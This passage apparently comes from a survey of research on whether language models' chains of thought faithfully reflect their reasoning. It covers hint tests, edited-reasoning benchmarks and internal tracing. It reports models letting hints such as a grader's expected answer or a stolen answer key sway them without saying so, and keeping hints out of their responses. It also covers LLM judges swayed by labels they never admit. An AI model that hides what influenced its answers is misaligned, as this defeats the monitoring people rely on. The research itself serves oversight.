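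The result may not extend to exploits that take more work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often reveal their intent when an exploit requires several steps of reasoning and exploration, but frequently leave it out when the exploit is direct.

### Newer models, and how to count a disclosure

Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. The 498 questions again came from MMLU and GPQA. The hints were of the same six types but often more explicit. In 10,276 cases, a hint written into the prompt changed the model's answer to the wrong option that the hint favored. The table leaves out the visual hint, which only reordered the options and changed few answers.

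| Hint | What it tells the model | Answers swayed | Credited, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment | Credited, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favors this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
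| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | A stolen answer key lists this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models credited the hint 69.7% of the time overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its score in Anthropic's study, but this doesn't show that the model had improved. Young's explanations include the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader criterion for what counts as crediting a hint.

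The last two columns of the table show how much that criterion matters. In the keyword method, a program searches the chain for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counts any match as a disclosure. Only chains without a match go to a panel of three language models, which vote on whether the answer depended on the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every chain on whether the answer depended on the hint. If a model writes that a professor favors C, works through the problem as if independently, and settles on C, the keyword method would count this as a disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not.

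For the professor's hint, the keyword method found 883 disclosures that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 found only 2 that the keyword method missed. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the keyword method, at 98.9%, and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment, at 68.3%. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable, but a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), reports these reversals and recommends publishing a range of results from several methods.

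Young compared the automatic methods with each other but not with human labels, so the data don't show which is more accurate. Even high agreement with human labels can mislead. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model as a judge, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But by those labels, only 36% of the chains it marked as crediting the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the chains that credited the hint. If these figures describe the same chains, about 16% credited the hint, and a judge that always answered no would have agreed with the labels about 84% of the time.

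The result also depends on which text the judge reads. A reasoning model writes a chain and then a separate response for the user. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains in Young's data mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the responses did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its chains and in none of its responses. Young describes this as suppression, though a response may omit the hint simply because it is a short summary. If a split pipeline passed only the response to the evaluator, the evaluator would not see most of these disclosures.

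### Predicting the answer to a changed question

The hint test only covers influences the researcher thought to add. Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test of whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the model would answer a changed question. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model explains that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

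Luo and colleagues evaluated the removal wrapper with the normalized simulatability gain, a measure from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). That paper tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them about real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second question from the answer to the first, once with the explanation and once without.

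For all 18 models, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which was 11.0% to 36.5% of the greatest possible improvement. That share varied by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

In one of these dilemmas, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation. It let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Across the models for which Mayne and colleagues report a rate, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

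An outsider's plausible guess can also help the predictor, so a good score doesn't prove that a model has reported its own reasoning. To test how much this matters, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The difference was statistically reliable in all five families, which suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the gain didn't depend on it.

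The benefit may also depend on the kind of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested open-ended explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with five predictors, the strongest being Claude Opus 4.8. The original models' explanations didn't improve prediction. After training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these claims were often wrong. A model's behavior on records with a few listed features is probably easier to explain than its behavior in general.

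Mayne and colleagues argue that the hint test will become less useful as models stop falling for hints. The open models in *Lie to Me* still fell for them, and the average share of answers that moved to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% to 44.6%. But METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time unless a prompt encouraged it to use them. Researchers testing such a model must either work with the few cases where it uses a clue or prompt it to behave unusually.

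### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it will leave out some causes, but the reasons it gives may still have helped produce the answer. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of chains did not credit the hint. Many of these chains passed other tests of faithfulness, including ones that delete the written reasoning.

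Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They sampled 128 chains of thought for each hinted question and, using only the chains that reached the hinted answer, estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would credit the hint. With a professor's hint and k = 16, the probability was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for the other two models. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples barely raised the probability. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor's hint is incomplete reporting.

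This is weak evidence, because the probability rises with k whenever a model occasionally mentions the hint. If each chain had an independent 13.4% chance of crediting the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so would be 1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁶ ≈ 0.9. The flat results for the other hints could reflect a much lower chance per chain. A user who receives one chain would still usually not learn about the hint.

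Their stronger evidence comes from removing the hint from the question while keeping the chain that the model wrote under its influence. Let p(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The hint's effect has a direct part and an indirect part:

direct = p(hinted question, plain chain) − p(plain question, plain chain)

indirect = p(plain question, hinted chain) − p(plain question, plain chain).

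If the chain were only a justification added afterwards, the indirect effect should be near zero. With the professor's hint, it was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains never credited the hint. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the questions. For Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, hints in metadata had a negative indirect effect, meaning that its chains made the hinted answer less likely.

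Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Thought Branches* that a chain's indirect effect does not come only from the model copying the hinted answer stated at the end of the chain. They took 40 problems on which a hint had swayed a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and for each chose one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, not in one jump at the end.

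Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. The written reasons therefore contributed to the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava claim, but the hint influenced which reasons the model wrote.

The best reply to the objection is that a reader who knows the chain contributed to the answer still can't tell that a professor's opinion influenced it. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that is complete, among other requirements, so a chain that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by their definition, whatever else it did. The dispute is therefore partly about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, and they don't claim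 that all chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains for communication and monitoring, but check them further before relying on them as explanations. A low disclosure rate shows that readers would miss the influence, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

METR's study suggests that readers can often detect an influence that the model doesn't admit. Its researchers wrote clues of varying difficulty, some of which the model could decipher only by writing out steps. In one illustration, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. It doesn't admit using the clue, but a reader can see the calculation. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written steps, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown the steps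 nor mentioned the clue.

In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 read the question, the chain of thought and the response, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had really solved the problem. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. Models often failed to mention clues simple enough to use without written steps, but o3 did almost as well on those.

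However, the math problems were too hard for the models to solve, so a correct answer with no real derivation probably stood out. On an easier question, such as the triangle problem, a model can write a sound derivation of the hinted answer, so its use of the hint should be much harder to detect. METR's special prompt may also have made the models mention clues more often than usual.

### Applying the test to a split pipeline

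In a split pipeline, the researcher can show the hint to the reasoner, the evaluator or both. Each version needs a run without the hint for comparison, and the researcher should record the reasoner's proposed answer as well as the final one.

| Hint shown to | Chain the evaluator reads | What a move to the hinted answer indicates | Text that should credit the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner only | Written with the hint in view | The hint acted through the reasoner's output, and the evaluator didn't correct it | The reasoner's chain |
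| Evaluator only | Kept from the plain run | The hint changed the evaluator's judgment | The evaluator's explanation |
| Both | Written with the hint in view | Either module, or both, followed the hint | Both |

The third version is the realistic one when the user writes "I think the answer is C" and both modules receive the whole prompt. The evaluator may then agree with the reasoner because the same hint swayed both, so we could learn little about the reasoning from their agreement. Comparing this version with the first shows how much removing the user's opinion from the evaluator's prompt would help.

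Studies of language models as judges show why the evaluator should be tested separately. *The Silent Judge* (2025) asks a model to choose the better of two texts and explain its choice. The researchers label the texts as the work of a human, an expert or a language model, or date them to 1950 or 2025, without changing their content. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), such labels often changed the verdicts, and the judges seldom acknowledged it. The verdicts shifted more on creative writing than on factual explanations, presumably because creative work has less definite standards. These judges compared finished texts, so the results may not apply exactly to evaluators that check steps.

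*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes five conditions for testing such judges: Blind, Truth, Flip, Placebo and Reveal-After. For an evaluator of reasoning, these could mean giving it no label, a true label, a false label, an irrelevant label, or the label only after its verdict. The irrelevant label is a useful control because any added text might change a verdict. If "checked on a Tuesday" changes as many verdicts as "written by an expert", the claim of expertise isn't causing the changes.

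A hint can also reach the reasoner through a document or a tool, such as an email search. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open models. They asked about matters of opinion, such as a vote on resettling refugees, and supplied information about the user's views. This information appeared in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either an explicit summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views.

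The answers followed the user's views at broadly similar rates in all four conditions (43% to 58%). But every model disclosed a decision to tailor its answer more often when the information came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Disclosure was also more common in every model when the information was explicit. A hint test that uses only the user's message may therefore overestimate disclosure in a pipeline that retrieves documents.

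Instructions did not reliably reduce the difference in disclosure between messages and tools. A prompt that told models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the difference for only seven of the 15 models, sometimes by making disclosure worse for messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

Gema and colleagues also report a measure that suits split pipelines better than the disclosure rate alone:

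hidden influence = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − disclosure rate).

Suppose a single model follows the hint in 40% of cases and discloses it in 70% of those, while a pipeline follows it in 10% and discloses it in 20% of those. The pipeline has less hidden influence (8%, compared with 12% for the single model), even though its disclosure rate is worse. If a pipeline blocked the hint completely, hidden influence would be zero and the disclosure rate would be undefined, because there would be no swayed answers to count.

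## Testing explanations by changing the written reasoning

A hint test changes the question and lets the model write its reasoning freely. Researchers can also keep the question and edit the reasoning. Suppose a model has found that the hypotenuse of the triangle is 13 cm and answered 30 cm. A researcher changes the 13 in its chain of thought to 15, deletes everything after that number, and lets the model finish. If the model now answers 32 cm, the written hypotenuse affected its answer. If it still answers 30 cm, the answer may not have depended on that step, or the model may have corrected the error. The researcher should also let the model finish from the unedited chain, because its answer may vary from run to run.

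### Four edits to a saved chain

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four edits that later studies have adapted. The paper illustrates them with the question of what 5! equals. In the original chain, the model writes out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and gets 120.

| Edit | What the researcher does | Edited chain for 5! | Result if the model relies on the chain's content |
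|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the chain short and asks for the answer | Stops at 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 | Answer changes |
| Inserted mistake | Adds an error and has the model rewrite the rest | 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 100 | Answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the beginning and has the model rewrite the rest | "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5" | Answer stays |
| Filler | Replaces the chain with dots | … … … | Answer changes |

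Paraphrasing the chain of thought tests whether its exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. Replacing it with filler tests whether it helps only because the model gets to do more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues found evidence against both explanations for why chain of thought improves accuracy.

Truncating the reasoning and inserting mistakes into it gave broadly similar results. According to *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post about the research, answers depended most on the reasoning for the algebra problems in AQuA and the logic questions in LogiQA. They depended least on it for the science questions in ARC and OpenBookQA, which mainly test knowledge.

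This fits the earlier point that models rely on written steps for problems they can't solve without them. So does the finding that larger models relied less on their written steps for most tasks. But across tasks, how much a model relied on the steps was not strongly correlated with how much they improved its accuracy.

Zaman and Srivastava use a simpler filler test. They replace the whole chain with a single "..." because repeated dots give less reliable measurements, and they score the chain as faithful if the answer changes. They apply the test to chains in which the model did not credit a hint, and leave the hint in the question. If the answer then moves away from the hinted option, the chain had helped the hint influence the answer. A model may also change its answer because "..." is an unusual replacement for reasoning, so the test can overstate how much the chain's content mattered.

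### Planting a flawed argument

A single inserted mistake may be too small to matter. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a whole flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, and GPT-5 kept only those that were misleading, coherent and believable. Each of 12 open reasoning models first solved a problem normally, then received it again with the flawed argument at the start of its own reasoning and continued from there.

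The researchers used open models because many closed models have safeguards that prevent users from editing the reasoning. When the researchers supplied the argument in a conversation instead, closed models often treated it as the user's text.

The test relies on the idea of a stance, S, which is the answer that a piece of text supports. An output is stance-consistent if its reasoning, explanation and answer all have the same stance, or if the model openly identifies what was wrong with the earlier text when it changes course. The planted argument counts as earlier text. The reasoning has causal influence if

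S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a),

where r and a are the reasoning and answer from the normal run, and r_new and a′ are those the model writes after the planted argument. Han and colleagues call a model faithful on a problem if both outputs are stance-consistent and the reasoning has causal influence. They leave out problems where the model's normal reasoning already supports the same answer as the planted argument, because the argument would then give it no reason to change.

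In the triangle example, the model normally finds a perimeter of 30 cm and answers B. A planted argument could contain the error 25 + 144 = 225, which makes the hypotenuse 15 cm and the perimeter 32 cm. The table shows how RFEval would score four ways the model could continue from that argument.

| What the model does next | Stance-consistent | Causal influence | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 32 cm and answers C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
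| Points out that 25 + 144 = 169, returns to 30 cm and answers B | Yes | No | No |
| Switches to 30 cm without comment and answers B | No | No | No |
| Accepts 32 cm but answers B | No | Yes | No |

By this definition, a model that openly corrects the planted error counts as unfaithful, because its reasoning and answer end up where they were in the normal run. This seems wrong, since a reader could see how the model got from the error to B. Open correction probably accounts for only a minority of failures, though, because most involved unexplained changes of stance after the planted argument.

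The models were faithful in 50.3% of the cases tested. The table gives their overall scores and three of the seven areas.

| Model | Overall | Code | Mathematics | Legal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 24.7% | 47.9% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 68.5% | 26.5% | 44.9% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.2% | 29.0% | 32.6% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 38.3% | 29.5% | 70.6% |
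| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 58.7% | 20.8% | 33.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.5% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.5% | 27.9% | 31.3% | 80.5% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 46.3% | 21.2% | 7.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 48.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 59.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 22.0% | 16.1% | 39.6% |
| Magistral-Small | 26.1% | 12.3% | 7.0% | 45.4% |
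| All models | 50.3% | 24.2% | 28.1% | 70.2% |

Model size did not reliably predict faithfulness. The larger Qwen3 model scored much higher than the smaller one, but the larger gpt-oss model scored lower than its smaller counterpart. When they failed, the gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often departed from the planted argument as soon as they began to write, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models more often reached one conclusion in their reasoning and gave another in the explanation or answer.

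Failures were most common in code and mathematics. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix an error in these areas to finish the problem, and often does so without stating the correction, whereas a legal question can have several defensible arguments.

The benchmark may explain part of the difference. Graduate students who checked a sample of the planted arguments approved only 13 of 20 for code and 15 of 20 for mathematics, compared with at least 19 of 20 in every other area, and a model can more easily reject a bad argument. For code, the researchers also determined the answer's stance by running the program on test cases. A program with an accidental bug would therefore count as "incorrect" even if the model had reasoned to the right method, and this could look like an unexplained change of stance.

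### Reinforcement learning and accuracy in RFEval

Han and colleagues compared differently trained versions of the same models. MiMo-7B scored 60.1% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, and 46.3% when reinforcement learning was added. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 61.4% and 50.9%. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo-7B's score, from 59.3% for the base model to 58.7%. These results therefore concern the effect of adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning, in two small models.

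The researchers attribute the decline to rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, which don't require the reasoning to be consistent. Such rewards could also make a model more likely to abandon a flawed argument, whether or not it says so. The result fits the earlier finding by Yu and colleagues that rewarding correct answers can reduce how much the chain of thought causally affects the answer.

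Accuracy was also a poor guide to faithfulness. After accounting for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between them was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). A modest link is still possible, but the design makes a strong one unlikely because every planted argument leads to a wrong answer. A model that faithfully follows the argument therefore gets the answer wrong, and it can get the answer right by silently correcting the argument, which is unfaithful.

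### Repairs by an agent

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports the same kind of repair in a GPT-4o agent, a system that works through a task in several steps. Another model rewrites one of the agent's reasoning steps to contradict the original, for example by reversing a factual claim or swapping cause and effect. The agent then writes the remaining steps and a new answer. In the reported experiments, the edit always reversed the logic of the first step, so that it could affect as many later steps as possible.

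Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates how similar the new answer a* is to the original answer a, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*),

where S is now the similarity rating. If the edit was substantial but the answers are still very similar, the framework records a violation. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97.

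Khanzadeh calls this "reasoning theater", but also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If the agent stated that correction openly, the new chain would explain the new answer reasonably well. As in Paul and colleagues' test of GPT-4, the score penalizes a correction that most users would want. The high violation rates show that the agent didn't need its original first step to answer these questions, but not that the reasoning it wrote after the edit had no effect on its answer.

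The size of the experiment is also unclear. The paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but calculates its overall violation rate of 76.7% from 30 reasoning traces. It also reports rates of 92% and 96% in two separate categories, which can't both come from a total of 30 traces.

### Removing, isolating and shuffling steps

A researcher can also test written reasoning without inserting errors, by only removing or rearranging what the model wrote. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) split each chain of reasoning into sentences and run three tests. The necessity test removes one sentence at a time and measures how often the answer changes. The sufficiency test shows the model each sentence alone and measures how often it still gives the original answer. The order test shuffles the sentences three times. A chain of n sentences takes 2n + 3 calls to the model.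 The tests don't require access to the model's internals, so they work on closed models. They cost $1 to $2 per model and task.

They combine necessity and sufficiency into one score:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

SLRC stands for step-level reasoning capacity. Suppose a chain has six sentences. Removing either of two of them changes the answer, and one sentence is enough on its own to recover it. The chain's SLRC score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6) ≈ 0.28.

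They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table gives results for eight of the models on sentiment (deciding whether a film review is positive or negative) and on GSM8K word problems. The order columns give the share of answers that changed after shuffling.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Sentiment: order | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency | GSM8K: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
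| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 80.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 22% | 4.8% | 88.7% | 2.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 19% | 1.4% | 90.9% | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 38% | 28.4% | 70.5% | 27% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2% | 89.7% | 32% | 6.5% | 40.1% | 4.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 7.7% | 15.7% | 83.1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | not tested | 92.5% | 6.7% | not tested |
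| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 91% | 87.5% | 1.7% | 84% |

Basu and Chakraborty divide the results into three modes, using thresholds of 20% for necessity and 20 points for the gain in accuracy from writing a chain. In "genuine reasoning", the chain improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In "scaffolding", the chain improves accuracy but no particular step matters much. In "decoration", the chain doesn't improve accuracy much and no particular step matters much. A model's mode can change with the task. Kimi-K2.5 showed scaffolding on GSM8K, with a gain of 94 points and 1.4% necessity, but genuine reasoning when it sorted news articles by topic.

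### Why a low or high necessity score can mislead

A step may contribute to the answer even if removing it has no effect. If a reviewer complains about both the acting and the plot, a model that has noted both complaints can lose either one and still call the review negative. Basu and Chakraborty reply that sentences were often sufficient on their own, so the model can't have been combining them. But their prompts for the sufficiency test also contain the review, so the model could classify it directly. Also, the last sentence of the reasoning in their examples often states the conclusion, so a model that has lost an earlier step can copy the answer from there.

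The researchers' experiment with artificial problems suggests that redundancy affects necessity. When a review contained one clear cue, necessity was 3% for Claude Opus, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. When the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", it rose to 35%, 28% and 30% respectively. They accept that their estimates of decorative reasoning may be too high.

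The high scores are more doubtful. When given one sentence from its chain, o4-mini repeated its original verdict on a review only 1.6% of the time. It could see the review and had two possible verdicts, so guessing would have matched about half the time. The most likely explanation is that most of its replies were missing or unreadable and the scoring counted them as changed answers. If so, the same fault would also inflate the scores for necessity and order sensitivity.

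Kimi-K2.5's 0% accuracy on sentiment without a reasoning chain raises the same suspicion. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model cannot answer without reasoning, but guessing at random between the two verdicts would score about 50%.

They caught one error in their program for extracting answers on the news task, which sometimes picked a category that the model had mentioned only in passing. Fixing the error raised Claude Opus's measured accuracy on that task from 27% to 86% and lowered its measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

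This matters for the paper's main conclusion, which has changed. Passages from an earlier stage of the study describe 10 models and four tasks, with MiniMax-M2.5 as the main example of genuine reasoning. They conclude that each model needs its own test. The current version adds o4-mini, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Grok-4, and concludes that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the critical factor.

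The evidence for this comes largely from the added models, including o4-mini with its implausible scores. Basu and Chakraborty use Grok-4's reasoning version as an example of reasoning without reinforcement learning, but its developer, xAI, has not disclosed how it trained the model, and they infer the training from the behavior they want to explain. The conclusion also appears to conflict with RFEval, where adding reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness in both models that Han and colleagues compared directly. The two studies use different tests, so both results could be right, but RFEval's comparison is better controlled.

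### The proposed cure

When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but necessity rose only slightly, from 14.1% under the standard prompt to 15.4%.

The proposed training method, LC-CoSR, rewards a model when its answer depends on individual steps, and uses a mathematical bound intended to keep training stable. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers report an average reward of −0.13, compared with −0.34 for two other methods. They did not repeat the step tests after training, so they have not shown that the method fixes the problem they measured. A higher reward may not mean better results on those tests, and a model could earn it by spreading necessary information over more sentences without reasoning any better.

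### Corrupting and correcting edits

With free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking up to eight statements true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. One model marked seven statements true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6, as the rule requires.

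The other tasks were checking claims against a list of sub-questions, checking statements about tables by writing a query, and predicting a program's output by tracing its variables. The researchers tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, with Qwen 3's reasoning mode turned off. For each task, they measured how often the model's answer followed from its own structure, and how often it did so both before and after that structure was edited. The second rate was lower by an average of 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks, and by 7 points on the table task.

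Tracing a program shows why capable models can do worse. Suppose a function adds 1 to x, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. For x = 3, the correct trace has y = 4, and the output is 8. If the researcher changes the trace to y = 7, a model that uses the trace answers 14, while one that works directly from the code still answers 8. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but its output matched the trace both before and after the edit in only 16%. On the grading task, where the model needs the marks to get the grade, the strongest models' scores fell much less.

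The researchers corrupted the model's structure when it was right and corrected it when it was wrong. Models generally updated their answers to match corrupting edits more often than correcting ones. The difference was largest for grading and tables, and smallest for checking claims. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a human reviewer to fix a model's reasoning.

The asymmetry may come partly from differences between the problems, as well as from the direction of the edit. Correcting edits apply only to problems the model first got wrong, which are probably harder. Whatever misled the model is still in the question and may still affect the answer after the structure is corrected. A cleaner comparison would give the same model both a correct and an incorrect structure for every problem.

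### Handing the last step to a program

Somov and colleagues then had the models pass the structure to a program that calculated the answer. This almost eliminated the gap between how often the answer followed the structure before and after an edit. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. The exceptions were mainly small models that failed to copy the structure correctly. Gemma-2 2B, for example, still had a gap of 26 points on the grading task.

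The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was a failure of calculation. This is supported by one of their examples, in which a model marked four statements true but gave a grade of 6, which was inconsistent even before any edit. For program traces, however, they think capable models were bypassing the trace and working from the code. The tool experiment can't generally separate these two explanations, because a program both does the calculation correctly and prevents the model from answering directly.

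Either explanation supports having a program do the last step of a pipeline. If a teacher then changes a mark in the checklist, the grade changes with it. The solver in Lyu and colleagues' pipeline provides the same advantage, with the same limits. In the experiment, the model still had to copy the edited structure into a request to the program, so it could have altered the structure. Sending the structure directly to the program would also remove that risk.

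Stronger instructions did not reliably make the model follow the structure. Somov and colleagues told models to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. The share of cases in which Qwen-3 8B followed the structure both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 63% for grading, but fell from 31% to 21% for checking claims. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited structure raised this share to 73% for grading. For checking claims, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share almost unchanged, at 29%.

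### When a model only obeys the text

An edit that changes the answer shows that the written reasoning can control the answer, but not that it did so in the original run. Suppose a model chooses B because of a hint and then writes the usual calculation to justify it. A researcher changes the last line of that calculation to "the perimeter is 32 cm", and the model answers C. The edited text affected the new answer, but the original answer still came from the hint.

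Basu and Chakraborty found signs of such obedience. They showed models their own reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, and asked whether they agreed. Models with higher SLRC scores were more likely to agree with the wrong answer. The researchers therefore multiply SLRC by the share of wrong answers a model rejects, and call the result the Reasoning Integrity Score. Across 11 models, this score correlated with how often a model detected a planted arithmetic error (ρ = 0.66). Despite its name, the score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. The doubts about the SLRC figures also apply to it.

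Choosing the edit carefully can reduce the problem. Changing the last line mostly tests whether the model copies it. Changing the hypotenuse to 15 cm and deleting the rest is more informative, because the model must use the new value to reach 32 cm. If the researcher leaves the old last line in place, the model can copy 30 cm from it and appear not to have used the hypotenuse. Letting the model rewrite the rest avoids this, but gives it a chance to repair the error. Running the test both ways and reading the new text helps the researcher tell copying from repair.

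In a split pipeline, the researcher can edit the reasoner's chain before the evaluator reads it. If the answer doesn't change, the evaluator may have done its job by catching the error, so the researcher should record its objections along with its answer. Suppose the correct answer is 30 cm and the edited chain says that 25 + 144 = 225. An evaluator that answers 30 cm and points out the false sum has checked the chain. If it answers 30 cm without mentioning the error, it has probably worked out the answer from the question instead.

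## Testing explanations against the model's internal computation

One person adds 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1. Another estimates that the sum is a little over 90 and works out separately that it must end in 5. Both get 95, and both would get the right answer to any other sum, so an observer can't tell the two methods apart by changing the numbers and checking the answers.

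Tests that change only text are limited because a model can repair an edited step, or follow an edit without having used the original step. A researcher with access to the model itself can also record its internal vectors, remove parts of them, or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

### A traced addition

To trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the sum in the earlier example, researchers broke the model's internal vectors into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped which features activated which others as the model worked out the answer.

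The trace showed two parallel paths. The approximate lookup estimated the size of the sum. The other path computed the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. The only number of about the right size that ends in 5 is 95.

The model's explanation, that it added digit by digit and carried the 1, is plausible and describes a valid method. It correctly attributes the last digit to 6 and 9. But the trace contained no carrying, and the explanation omits the estimate that determined the first digit. The model presumably learned to describe addition from human explanations and learned to do addition separately.

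The model gave its account after answering, so the account wasn't a chain of thought. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to get the answer. The example shows that a model can misdescribe a calculation it has just done correctly, but it doesn't show how often a model's written reasoning misdescribes how it reaches an answer.

### Removing the concepts that two routes share

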